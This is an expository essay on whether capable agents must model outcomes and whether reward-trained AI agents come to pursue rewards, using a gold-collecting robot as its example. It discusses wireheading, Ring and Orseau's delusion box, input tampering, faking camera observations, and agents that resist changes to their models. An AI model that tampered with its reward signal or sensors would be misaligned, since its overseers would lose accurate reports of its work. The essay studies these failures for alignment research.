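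Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents do well on average. Suppose one side of a bet has an 80 per cent chance of success and the other 20 per cent. A robot that picks the worse side with probability *w* lowers its chance of success by 0.6*w* from a possible 0.8, a relative loss of 0.75*w*. If that loss is at most 3 per cent, the robot picks the worse side at most 4 per cent of the time. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore distinguish situations in which different bets are better. When the agent can't see everything, its memory has to preserve these distinctions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses the same question for agents that must infer their circumstances from past experience.

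But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. If none of the gold robot's tasks depends on what happens when it edits its register, it can be highly competent at mining without representing what such an edit would do, and so without knowing how to wirehead.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that real agents are not equally competent everywhere. They prove that any imperfect agent whose action depends only on the goal and the present state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can multiply: a robot that is 90 per cent as likely as a perfect robot to complete each of a job's 22 stages is only about 10 per cent as likely to complete them all. The accuracy that Richens and colleagues guarantee may therefore stop improving as the goals get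 deeper.

Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge one action at a time. For ten digs in the hill and a failure rate of 5 per cent, they guarantee an error of at most 0.06, compared with 0.19 from the earlier formula at depth 10. But the examiner must already know the true probability to check the agent against it. The procedure also doesn't rule out that the robot knows the hill very well but is completely wrong about the lake.

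The original theorem doesn't cover a robot that only ever collects gold, because the robot doesn't take on a wide range of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents that are optimal for a single reward function and notes that their policies don't contain full information about the environment. How much the robot must know depends on how varied its surroundings are and how many steps it needs to reach the gold.

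### Rats that stop working for spoiled food

Psychologists can test more directly whether an animal acts on an expected outcome by changing how much the animal likes that outcome and seeing whether its behaviour changes before it can learn anything new about the action.

In a typical outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let it eat the pellets away from the lever and make it ill afterward. When it returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, it presses less than rats that still like the pellets. *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) describes a variant in which rats learn to pull a chain for one food and press a lever for another. If a rat first eats its fill of one food, it turns to the action that brings the other, which a general loss of appetite would not explain.

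Habit can't explain this. A habit links a situation to an action, and past rewards determine the strength of the link. The rat has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so nothing has weakened the link. The policy-gradient formula has the same limitation. Suppose the gold robot has learned to dig 62 per cent of the time, and its builders then announce that gold is worthless. The formula changes nothing until the robot digs and receives a lower reward. The rat adjusts before pressing the lever and getting a bad pellet, so it must combine its knowledge that the lever brings pellets with its knowledge that pellets are now bad.

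Solway and Botvinick report several related findings. Rats press a lever less often once food arrives whether or not they press it. In another experiment, rats earned one kind of sugar by pressing the right lever and then the left, and a different kind by pressing them in the opposite order. After eating their fill of one sugar, they favoured the sequence that brought the other. Rats can also learn where paths lead without a reward. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett let rats run through a maze for several sessions with no food at the exit. Once they had found food there, they immediately entered far fewer blind alleys.

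Yet the same animals can also act from habit. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had earned 500 did not. With enough practice, a rat can keep working for food it no longer wants. An agent therefore needs to represent the outcome to adapt at once to a new situation, but it can perform well in a familiar one without doing so.

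### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can look for expected outcomes more directly in artificial networks. A common test is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a careless push can trap a box against a wall and make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network by model-free reinforcement learning on small boards with four boxes. They gave it no world model or planning procedure, but it solved more puzzles when it had extra computing steps before its first move.

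In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined the internal activity of such a network. They trained simple detectors, called probes, to read two things from this activity for each square of the board: from which of four directions the player would next step onto the square, if at all, and in which of four directions the player would next push a box off it. The probes revealed routes that the network later followed. As it computed, the network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and dropped routes that would not work.

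Successful probes don't by themselves prove that a network plans. Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether a trained probe finds a model in the network, supplies the model itself, or does some of both. Bush and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity to represent a different route, and could make the player take it. This is good evidence that the network uses these representations to choose its moves.

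Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had found similar plans in 2024 in a network with 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards. They could predict the network's future moves from its internal activity and change those moves by altering that activity. The network had also learned to walk in circles at the start of hard puzzles, which gave it time to compute before committing to a push.

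These networks fit the first half of the argument much better than a doorstop does, because they represent where the boxes will go and that representation affects what they do. But Sokoban is hard to solve without looking ahead, so the experiments show that training can produce planning when a task requires it, not that every capable network plans.

### Thermostats and goals that nobody wrote down

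The opposing view is that much successful behaviour needs no forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that machines can behave intelligently by continually sensing and responding. A thermostat works this way, holding a room at around 20 degrees without predicting how warm the room will be.

Even acting in advance doesn't require a forecast. Conant and Ashby describe how a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in its brain produces more heat if the blood cools, but when icy air blows past, nerves in the skin trigger the response earlier, and the blood becomes warmer without cooling first. A fixed connection from skin to muscle would be enough to produce this. Such connections fail when circumstances change in ways they weren't prepared for, which is when the rat's knowledge of outcomes becomes useful.

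The case for Brooks depends partly on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Brooks's machines also have world models under a definition that broad, but then we learn little from the first half of the argument about what goes on inside them.

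In a related dispute on a web forum, one participant defined a system's goals as the events it tends to bring about, whether or not anything inside it represents them. Another objected that volcanoes and protons would then have goals. The first accepted this, but said that speaking of goals is useful only when a system's workings are too complicated for us to follow and we can still predict its results.

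The objector's best example was a pair of machines that paint everything blue. Someone installs a button that would alter people's brains so that everything looked blue to them. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. If the first machine always switches to whatever makes the most things look blue to people, it is reasonable to infer that something inside it keeps its behaviour directed at that result, whereas the other machine may just paint. The objector holds that goals are internal states and that a machine's effects are only evidence of them.

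This seems right about the first machine, but the internal state need not explicitly describe the goal. The gold robot might predict the results of its plans, count the bars in each result and choose the plan with the most. The words "as many bars as possible" would appear nowhere in its memory, and its goal would lie in how it compares the plans. An agent can therefore represent outcomes explicitly while its goal remains implicit, and such an agent has no internal description of the goal to want instead of the gold.

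### Being steered by an expectation without wanting it

Even if an intelligent agent must represent the outcomes it expects, and these representations cause its choices, the second half of the argument needs the further premise that an agent wants whatever representation causes its choices.

That premise can't be right as it stands. When the robot compares a hill where it expects eight bars with a river where it expects five, both expectations help cause its choice. If it had expected nine at the river, it would have gone there instead. The premise implies that the robot wants both representations, including the one that led it to reject the river. A robot that expects a tunnel to collapse also stays out because of that expectation, but it wants neither the expectation nor the collapse.

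The rat experiments also show that what an animal wants can change while its expectations stay the same. After its illness, a rat still knows that the lever brings pellets, and this knowledge now helps keep it away from the lever. Solway and Botvinick accordingly treat knowledge of outcomes and knowledge of their value as separate things that an animal has to combine. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also separates them, because its agent receives its goal as an instruction. The same robot, with the same world model, could therefore collect gold in the morning and avoid it in the afternoon.

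A defender could reply that the robot wants only the highest expectation, and chooses the hill to get it. This applies Welch's claim about computed measures to forecasts, and Dewey's answer applies here too. A robot that wanted high expectations would willingly give itself a false belief that every dig will succeed, but a robot that wanted gold would have no reason to. Both robots use representations of expected outcomes to choose their actions, but only the first scores its own future expectations as an outcome and values them above the gold. Some people seem to value their expectations this way, such as a patient who puts off opening a test result to keep hoping. But the need to represent outcomes is no reason to think that every intelligent agent must share this preference.

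## Whether the agent can aim at gold rather than the appearance of gold

An agent that never tampers with its reward counter may still fool its own sensors. In Plan C, the gold-collecting robot holds a picture of a thousand gold bars up to its camera. Whether the robot prefers this plan to digging depends on what its utility function takes as input.

An observation-based utility function counts the gold bars in the camera image, while a model-based one, like Hibbard's, counts the bars in the tray according to the agent's world model.

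| Plan | Bars the camera will show | Observation-based utility | Bars in the tray, according to the world model | Model-based utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: digging | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C: holding a picture of gold to the camera | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Present-goal evaluation does nothing to stop Plan C if the present goal is about what the camera shows.

A model-based robot avoids Plan C only if its model is right about the camera. Suppose the robot finds a panel that makes the camera show a thousand bars when slid across. It thinks the panel is probably a painting, but assigns a 2 per cent chance to the panel opening a store of real gold above the tray. Sliding the panel then has an expected yield of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 bars, twice as much as digging. The robot can easily correct this mistake by sliding the panel once and weighing the tray. It goes back to digging when its estimate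 of that chance falls below 1 per cent.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that can fake everything they sense. They divide the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box", which every observation passes through on its way to the agent. At each step the agent acts on the inner environment and writes the program that the box will run. The box initially passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything.

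The paper compares four agents, all based on AIXI, which differ mainly in what they get utility for:

| Agent | Source of utility | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, which is part of the observation | Yes | The box can always report the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set goal, once only and the sooner the better | Yes | Faking the observations is quicker |
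| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Yes | The box can produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently | Observations it made up cannot tell it about the inner environment |

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", and say that they give proofs only where possible. For the first two agents, they derive inequalities. Let *p* be the probability the reinforcement learner assigns to having a delusion box, and let *r* be the average reward for honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Honest work is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), assuming it always earns full reward in a world without a box. The agent will use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If digging earns 0.1 on average, the agent needs to be only about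 53 per cent sure that it has a box.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a far lower *p*, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If one faked picture of a full tray would meet its goal, and digging for real gold would take ten steps, it uses the box once *p* exceeds 2¹⁻¹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent.

The other two arguments are less rigorous. The knowledge-seeking argument covers only an agent that already predicts its environment perfectly. For an agent that is still learning, Ring and Orseau merely expect similar behavior.

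"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that its first three agents have no inherent interest in the environment, "but only in some inner value". This is true of those three, but it follows from how the paper defines them. Even the goal-seeking agent's goal depends only on its observations, and a reader on LessWrong complained that few people would call such an agent "goal-seeking". Hibbard's agents get utility from the state of the inner environment, but none of these four agents do. The knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box because it learns nothing from faked data, but it would not collect gold either.

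Faking observations can also keep an agent from seeing danger. Ring and Orseau consider this problem when they let the environment overwrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. The reinforcement learner can fake only its reward and keep its other observations accurate, so it can still watch for danger. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive. The goal-seeking agent usually has to replace the observations that would warn it. A robot with a picture over its lens can't see a rockfall, so it might look for somewhere safe before covering the lens, or decide to dig for gold instead.

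### Gliders beyond the screen

Yudkowsky used the Game of Life to argue that a goal about the outside world needs a world model. He imagined an AI whose designers want it to maximise the number of gliders on the grid. The AI senses only the cells that touch its screen. He challenged readers to find a quantity, calculated from the screen alone, that would correspond to the number of gliders elsewhere.

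Suppose the AI can build ten glider guns that fire away from it, or one that fires at its screen. The ten guns would fill the grid with gliders but leave the screen blank. With the single gun, gliders would keep appearing on the screen and breaking up as they arrive. An AI that counts gliders on its screen will build the single gun. Yudkowsky thought the only solution was to use the screen's history to update a model of the grid, and to count the gliders in the model. He warned that plausible minor errors in this design might still lead to wireheading.

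Tyler replied that this changes less than it seems to, because an agent has no information except its sensory inputs and internal state, and must calculate every utility from them. If it calculates utility from a model of the outside world, it must first have calculated that model from the same inputs. Tyler did not think this was a defect, since all agents have to work this way.

In a similar exchange on the forum, another participant answered that an AI can prefer one action to another because of their predicted effects on the world, even if it will never sense any difference. Suppose the robot has ten bars and is about to shut down for good, so it will sense nothing after its last action. It can send the bars by cart to its builders' vault, with a 90 per cent chance that they arrive, or tip them into the sea. A utility function based only on future observations rates the two actions equally,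 but one based on the number of bars in the vault gives the cart an expected value of 9 and the sea 0.

People also care about things they may never observe. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We want our names to be on the plaque, even though we might never find out if they were missing.

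Tyler's objection shows that an agent can't respond to a difference that doesn't affect its inputs or internal state. If a thief replaced the gold with copies that no available test could detect, the robot would go on guarding the copies. But the objection doesn't show that the robot's goal is to receive certain inputs. A weather forecaster calculates the chance of rain entirely from instrument readings, and the forecast is still about rain. Likewise, the robot calculates its score for the cart from past inputs, and the score is still about where the gold will end up.

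### Tampering with the input

Everitt and colleagues reach the same point from the designer's side by asking what a reward program could use to distinguish honest work from a trick like Plan C. They define input tampering as changing the relation between the observations and the features that matter for the task beyond the range the designers intended. Turning the camera a little stays within that range, but holding up a picture does not, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

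In one example, an agent in a grid world should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward program counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake moves with the agent like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

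One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The gold robot's reward program could then give nothing for bars that appeared just after the robot lifted a picture. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable history-based reward must exist, because the program can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In their grid world, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks to the right and stops. But designers who knew the right policy in such detail could install it directly. A useful program has to detect finished work however the agent does it, which is much harder.

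The other remedy, which Everitt and colleagues take from Hibbard, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. They note that a belief cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can express anything a belief-based reward can. Tyler makes the same point. The advantage of using beliefs is that the agent has already interpreted the history.

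Belief-based reward has two requirements. First, future observations must sometimes reveal the truth, because otherwise representing it would not improve the predictions the model is trained to make. The grid world meets this requirement because a fifth fake diamond clears the agent's view, so a model that keeps track of the real diamonds predicts better. Second, the reward program must read the model's beliefs correctly. Suppose the robot's model stores a 90 per cent chance that a lump is gold as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the program uses the first number as the reward. After further training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The program would then give a reward of 0.1 for the lump instead of 0.9, even though the contents of the tray had not changed.

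As with changes to the reward program, an agent that plans for changes to its model may try to prevent them. Under similar assumptions, an agent that ignores such changes when planning has no reason to interfere with them.

### What makes a metal gold

A robot whose goal concerns the tray rather than the picture may still pursue the appearance of gold. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold to an untrained eye. If the robot's world model has a single category for shiny yellow lumps, and its goal is to collect those, a tray of pyrites meets that goal.

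Around 1970 the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam independently argued that the word "gold" doesn't work like this. In the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagined people discovering that the metal they call gold is blue, and had looked yellow only because of an optical illusion around the mines. He argued that newspapers would then report that gold is blue, not that gold does not exist. Conversely, pyrites looks like gold but is a different substance. Colour helps people recognise gold, but it doesn't make something gold. Kripke held that, since gold is the element with atomic number 79, nothing without that atomic number could be gold.

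People used the word "gold" long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, so something else must have fixed what it referred to. Kripke imagines a naming ceremony at which someone points to some items and says that gold is the substance that all or almost all of them are made of. "Almost all" allows for mistakes in the sample. If 97 of 100 sample bars are gold and three are pyrites, the three were never gold. If the sample is half one metal and half another, Kripke thinks people might say there are two kinds of gold, or might stop using the word.

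Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before chemists could tell the liquids apart, a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts and feelings. Yet each used "water" for the liquid on his own planet. Putnam concluded that what a word refers to depends on more than what is in the speaker's head.

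Putnam gave the example of a metal X that Archimedes could not have distinguished from gold. Archimedes would have called X gold, and he would have been wrong. Putnam argued that Archimedes might well have come to agree, even without a modern theory. If he had seen X separate into two metals when melted, for instance, he would have doubted that it was gold. A test for gold is therefore a way of identifying the substance, and a better test can show that its result was wrong. Most people who wear gold wedding rings don't know the tests and rely on experts who do.

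What an agent aims at can depend on its history as well as its present circuits, which is relevant to Tyler's objection. Suppose two robots have identical programs and memories, but one was shown bars of gold by its builders and the other was shown bars of X. If both aim to collect "the metal those bars were made of", they make the same calculations but aim at different metals.

To aim at gold rather than the appearance of gold, a robot has to treat its own tests as fallible. It doesn't get this goal just because its builders use the word "gold". Suppose it can carry only one of two yellow lumps, one gold and one pyrites, and an assay costs a tenth of a bar. If its goal is whatever looks like gold, either lump is worth 1 bar, so it never pays for the assay. If its goal is actual gold, choosing blindly is worth 0.5 bars on average, and paying for the assay is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

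The builders also have to decide what counts as the same metal. For Putnam, two liquids are the same if they share their important physical properties, but which properties are important depends on people's interests. "Water" sometimes means the pure chemical and sometimes means whatever is in Lake Michigan. Whether an alloy that is three quarters gold belongs in the tray also depends on what the builders want it for. *Externalism without Essentialism* points to a related assumption in Kripke's account, that a sample can contain two kinds only if some items belong to one and the rest to the other. But every gold bar is both gold and metal, so pointing to gold bars does not by itself determine whether copper counts as what the robot should collect.

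### When the robot's concepts change

A robot that learns about the world may replace the concepts its builders used to define its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the agent then no longer has a clear way to apply its goal.

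An agent with an observation-based utility function never has this problem, because its possible observations stay the same however its beliefs change. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent may manipulate a signal that represents those changes. A goal defined by observations therefore survives any change of theory, but it also favours Plan C.

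De Blanc's own method translates the goal by mapping each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, so that the agent can value a new state by the old states it corresponds to. A second map goes in the other direction. With good maps, each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent will sense. De Blanc measures the differences with the same kind of formula as the risk in active inference, and a program searches for the maps that make the total smallest.

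He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best result of ten runs was:

| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal had been the old third place |
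|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The imitation is imperfect. If the agent steps left from the fifth place, the new model predicts it will arrive at the fourth. Going through the old model gives the fourth place a probability of only about 0.72, and the third most of the rest. The translated goal is still for the agent to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect.

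The last column applies de Blanc's map to a different goal, for which the answer is less obvious. In the old corridor, the third place was both third from the left and next to the right-hand end. In the new corridor these are different places, and the map assigns a higher value to the one next to the end. The original goal did not specify which of the two mattered, so that choice came from the map.

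The problem is harder with gold. Suppose the robot's old model distinguished only between a tray holding yellow metal and an empty one, and its new model distinguishes gold from pyrites, which look the same to the camera. For the two models to agree about what the camera shows, the map has to send both gold and pyrites to "yellow metal". The robot will then value pyrites as highly as gold. On Kripke's account, pyrites never counted as gold, but de Blanc's method preserves the way the old model sorted things, including its mistakes.

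He offers the method only as a start and calls it ad hoc. It works for a limited class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

### Wentworth's pointers

De Blanc's agent has direct access to both models, but an AI that works for people has to connect its own model to concepts in their heads. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. People value things they infer and never sense directly, such as other people's happiness. Statisticians call these latent variables, and the problem is to find what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to them.

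Wentworth thinks two reasonable demands are in tension. We want our values to be satisfied in fact, not just to believe they are, but we define the things we value within our own model of the world, and some of them may not exist. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, and there may be no fact about the world that would satisfy this wish. An AI that uses our model may predict badly, but a better model may not contain our concepts.

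In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the pictures rarely show it. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in the news, so the AI learns that they prefer worlds where genocide goes unreported. If the gold robot's builders ranked photographs of trays, the robot might similarly learn to produce trays that look good in photographs. Asking people to rank the AI's actions would not be enough, because they can't foresee all the results and may have no concepts for some of them.

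Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts like "tree". Trees share a pattern, so examining one tells us about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this pattern, because it is useful for prediction. Gold should be an easy case, since melting one bar tells us the melting point of the others.

One reader suggested that an advanced AI would understand English well enough to know what we meant. Wentworth agreed that it might, but answered that its designers must also make it act on that meaning. Suppose they trained an AI to get someone to press a button, and that person promised to press it in exchange for a fusion power plant design. The AI might know exactly what the person wanted and still deliver a design with side effects that nobody would notice until after the person pressed the button.

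### What can stay fixed

Tyler said that an agent's ultimate goal has to stay fixed while everything else it values can change. For a goal about gold, "fixed" could mean several things. Suppose the robot has a hundred yellow bars in its tray and discovers that thirty of them are pyrites:

| What stays fixed | Value of the tray afterwards | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The formula, applied to whatever the new model stores in the same place | Unpredictable | A change in how the model stores beliefs can reverse the goal |
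| The way the old model sorted things | 100 | It keeps old mistakes |
| The substance in the builders' sample | 70 | It needs a fairly pure sample and a decision about which properties matter |
| The builders' own way of settling such questions | Probably 70 | The robot has to learn it, and might influence it |

Another reader of Wentworth's post argued that people already know how to cope when something they valued turns out not to exist, and that an AI should settle such questions by learning which ways of coping its builders endorse. Wentworth thinks there is probably a general method for matching concepts between models, provided it can report failure in cases like the ghosts. The two proposals are compatible, because when the method reports failure, someone still has to decide what to do next.

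It seems best to fix the meaning of "gold" as the substance in the sample. The robot can then revise every belief about gold, including how to recognise it, without changing what it is trying to collect. As in Yudkowsky's external reference semantics, it also has no reason to redefine "gold" to include pyrites. An assay that lowers its count from 100 bars to 70 can be worth doing, because the robot can then replace the 30 useless bars. A robot that aimed for a high count would have a reason to avoid the assay.

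### Looking for the goal in a trained network

When a network learns its own model, nobody labels the part that stands for gold. Researchers have begun to look for such parts in trained systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal, since an agent may pursue a goal sensibly but miss it because it is mistaken about its surroundings. The researchers have a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid world, and they train probes to reconstruct its picture of the grid, which they call a cognitive map, from its internal activity. They then judge its moves against this map, and also look for plans in its internal activity. If the gold robot walked east when the gold was in the west, a map with gold in the east would suggest a false belief rather than a different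 goal.

A belief-based reward program would need something like these probes to read the robot's beliefs. But a probe trained only on cases where the camera is accurate can't distinguish gold in the tray from gold in the picture, because the two always occur together in those cases. Its designers would have to include cases where they know that the camera is wrong and that the robot has evidence of the error.

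The same difficulty affects the goal that a network learns. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it with agents that see mazes as images. In each new maze, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The twelve possible objects combine three colours with four shapes, so besides the red cross there are three other red objects and two other crosses. If the red cross is the only object in the maze, an agent that seeks red things, one that seeks crosses and one that seeks only red crosses all earn the same reward. Some training mazes contain a second object that brings no reward. A red ring would distinguish the agent that seeks red things from the other two, but it would take a black or blue cross to distinguish the agent that seeks crosses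 from the one that seeks only red crosses.

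## What animals, people and AI systems trained by reward turn out to pursue

The agents in those mazes could learn to seek red things or crosses, but they had no way to reach their reward counters. To find out whether learning by reward also produces a desire for the reward itself, researchers need a learner that can trigger its reward directly, and the first such learners were rats.

### Rats with a lever to their own brains

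In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, psychologists at McGill University, reported an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send a brief current through an electrode in their brains. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, spent most of their time pressing the lever while it delivered current. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters switched off the current, the rats soon stopped pressing.

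Africa and Ting write that the rats stimulated themselves instead of seeking natural rewards such as food. Later experiments on that choice had mixed results. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave hungry rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for current. Some rats spent so much of the hour pressing for current that they began to starve. But Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had reported in 1964 that rats with access to current all day still found time to eat and sleep.

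Pressing the lever is the closest animal counterpart to Plan B, in which the gold robot writes 1,000 in its register. As Welch would expect, an animal that evolved to find food and mates will trigger its reward directly if it can. But the causal account of reward fits this behaviour equally well. The rats began to press regularly only after they had felt the current, much as a robot that once edits its register by accident becomes more likely to do so again. The experiment could favour Welch's view over the causal account only if a rat worked out how the lever was wired and went to it before feeling any current, which rats can't do.

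The rats may not even have enjoyed the current. Kent Berridge and Valenstein found in 1991 that stimulation that made rats eat more did not increase the facial movements rats make when they taste something pleasant. A signal can therefore drive an animal to act without giving it pleasure.

It is also unclear what an animal's reward counter would be. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that nobody awards points to an animal in the wild. It senses the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and its brain has to work out how good that is. They suggest that animals and people try to bring several quantities, such as food, water or money, to desired levels called set points. On their account, the reward for an action is how much closer it brings these quantities to their set points.

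Suppose a rat is four units short of water and one unit short of food. Its distance from the set points is √(4² + 1²) = 4.12. A unit of water reduces this distance to √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, a reward of 0.96. A unit of food reduces it only to √(4² + 0²) = 4, a reward of 0.12, so the rat drinks. Once it is no longer thirsty, more water brings no reward.

This theory is closest to the view that goals are a kind of belief, because the rat acts to make its condition match one that its brain already represents. Juechems and Summerfield extend it to people, who set themselves goals such as climbing a mountain and will even finish a task at a known loss. The electrode experiment is harder for the theory to explain, since pressing a lever 7,500 times brings a rat no closer to being fed or watered. The theory can explain the pressing if the current makes the brain register an improvement that has not happened.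 The rat would then be more like a robot with a faulty gauge than one that had been pursuing a high reading all along.

### Skulls, ignorance and present values

People understand far more than rats about where pleasure comes from, yet few try to stimulate their brains directly. A commenter on Heinisch's post who repeated Welch's argument said this is because the skull makes the brain hard to reach and because people who have never felt direct stimulation do not know what they are missing. The commenter wrote that anyone given a button for direct stimulation would be unable to stop after pressing it a few times.

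Tomasik offers a different explanation, that people care about more than their own happiness. He describes a parent whose utility is the parent's own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children. Everyone in the family has a happiness of 6. The parent can enter a machine that provides perfect happiness and the belief that the children are perfectly happy too, but the abandoned children's happiness would actually fall to 1.

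| Choice | Parent's happiness | Each child's happiness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 6 | 6 | 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
| Enter, judged beforehand | 10 | 1 | 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11 |
| Enter, judged by beliefs inside the machine | 10 | 10 | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 |

The parent decides before entering, so they compare 12 with 11, which is present-goal evaluation. Tomasik adds that people can't choose to believe something pleasant because no nerves run from the parts of the brain that make decisions to the connections that store beliefs. This is another physical barrier, so part of his explanation supports the reader's.

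One medical case bears on both explanations. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could control the current herself and discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. Eventually she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current.

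This fits the reader's prediction so far, but at times she also begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back a little later. If a high signal had been her only goal, she would have had no reason to ask for limits. She evidently judged the stimulation by other values, as Tomasik says people do, but that judgement wasn't enough to stop her. Tomasik's argument explains why someone would refuse to start pressing better than it explains how she could resist after pressing many times. It is hard to generalise from one patient, especially since doctors wrote about her because her case was unusual, and she also had severe pain to relieve.

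### Asking people whether they would plug in

A thought experiment can offer people perfect pleasure with neither the skull nor ignorance in the way. If people pursued their own reward counters, they should accept. Robert Nozick described such an offer, the experience machine, in 1974 and expected people to refuse it. When Dan Weijers put a version of the question to students, 84 per cent said they would not connect.

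In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked whether people refuse because they value reality or because they dislike change. He reversed the question by telling students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, because of a mistake. They could stay connected or return to a real life that they did not remember. He gave different groups different descriptions of that life:

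| Real life outside the machine | Students who would stay connected |
|---|---|
| No description | 46% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The most likely explanation for these choices is that many people prefer the life they already know, whether it is inside or outside the machine. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, most of those who knew nothing bad about the life outside would leave, but about half stayed. If only pleasant experience mattered, one would expect the artist's life to attract more people than an unknown one.

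Later studies support this in part. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already divided his time between the machine and reality, and so had no single familiar life to protect, opinion split roughly evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that about three in ten people would enter the machine, about half would take a pill with a similar effect, and about nine in ten would take a pill that improved their abilities and left them in touch with reality. People therefore object partly to the tanks and wires and partly to losing touch with the world.

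De Brigard's results complicate Tomasik's argument but don't refute it. Someone who has spent years with friends in a simulation may care about those friends, so judging the choice by their present values can give them a reason to stay. The surveys count against the claim that people secretly want only pleasure, but they can't test whether pressing the button would change people's minds, because no respondent had pressed one.

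### Wanting the gold, the grade or the number

Researchers can run such tests on AI systems, not just imagine them, but they first have to separate several motives that look alike during training. Suppose an inspector looks into the gold robot's tray after every trip and gives it a grade, and a wire carries the grade to the robot's register. Throughout training, the inspector has given high grades for gold, and all the gold has been in the hill. The robot may have learned to pursue the gold, the grade or the figure in the register, or it may just have learned to go to the hill and bring back whatever it finds there.

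All four robots behave identically during training. Three changes would tell them apart:

| What the robot pursues | The inspector starts rewarding brass, but the builders still want gold | The robot can edit its register | The gold moves to the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in the tray | Brings gold | Leaves the register alone | Goes to the river |
| A high grade | Brings brass | Leaves the register alone | Goes to the river |
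| A high figure in the register | Brings brass | Edits the register | Goes to the river |
| Trips to the hill | Goes to the hill | Goes to the hill | Goes to the hill |

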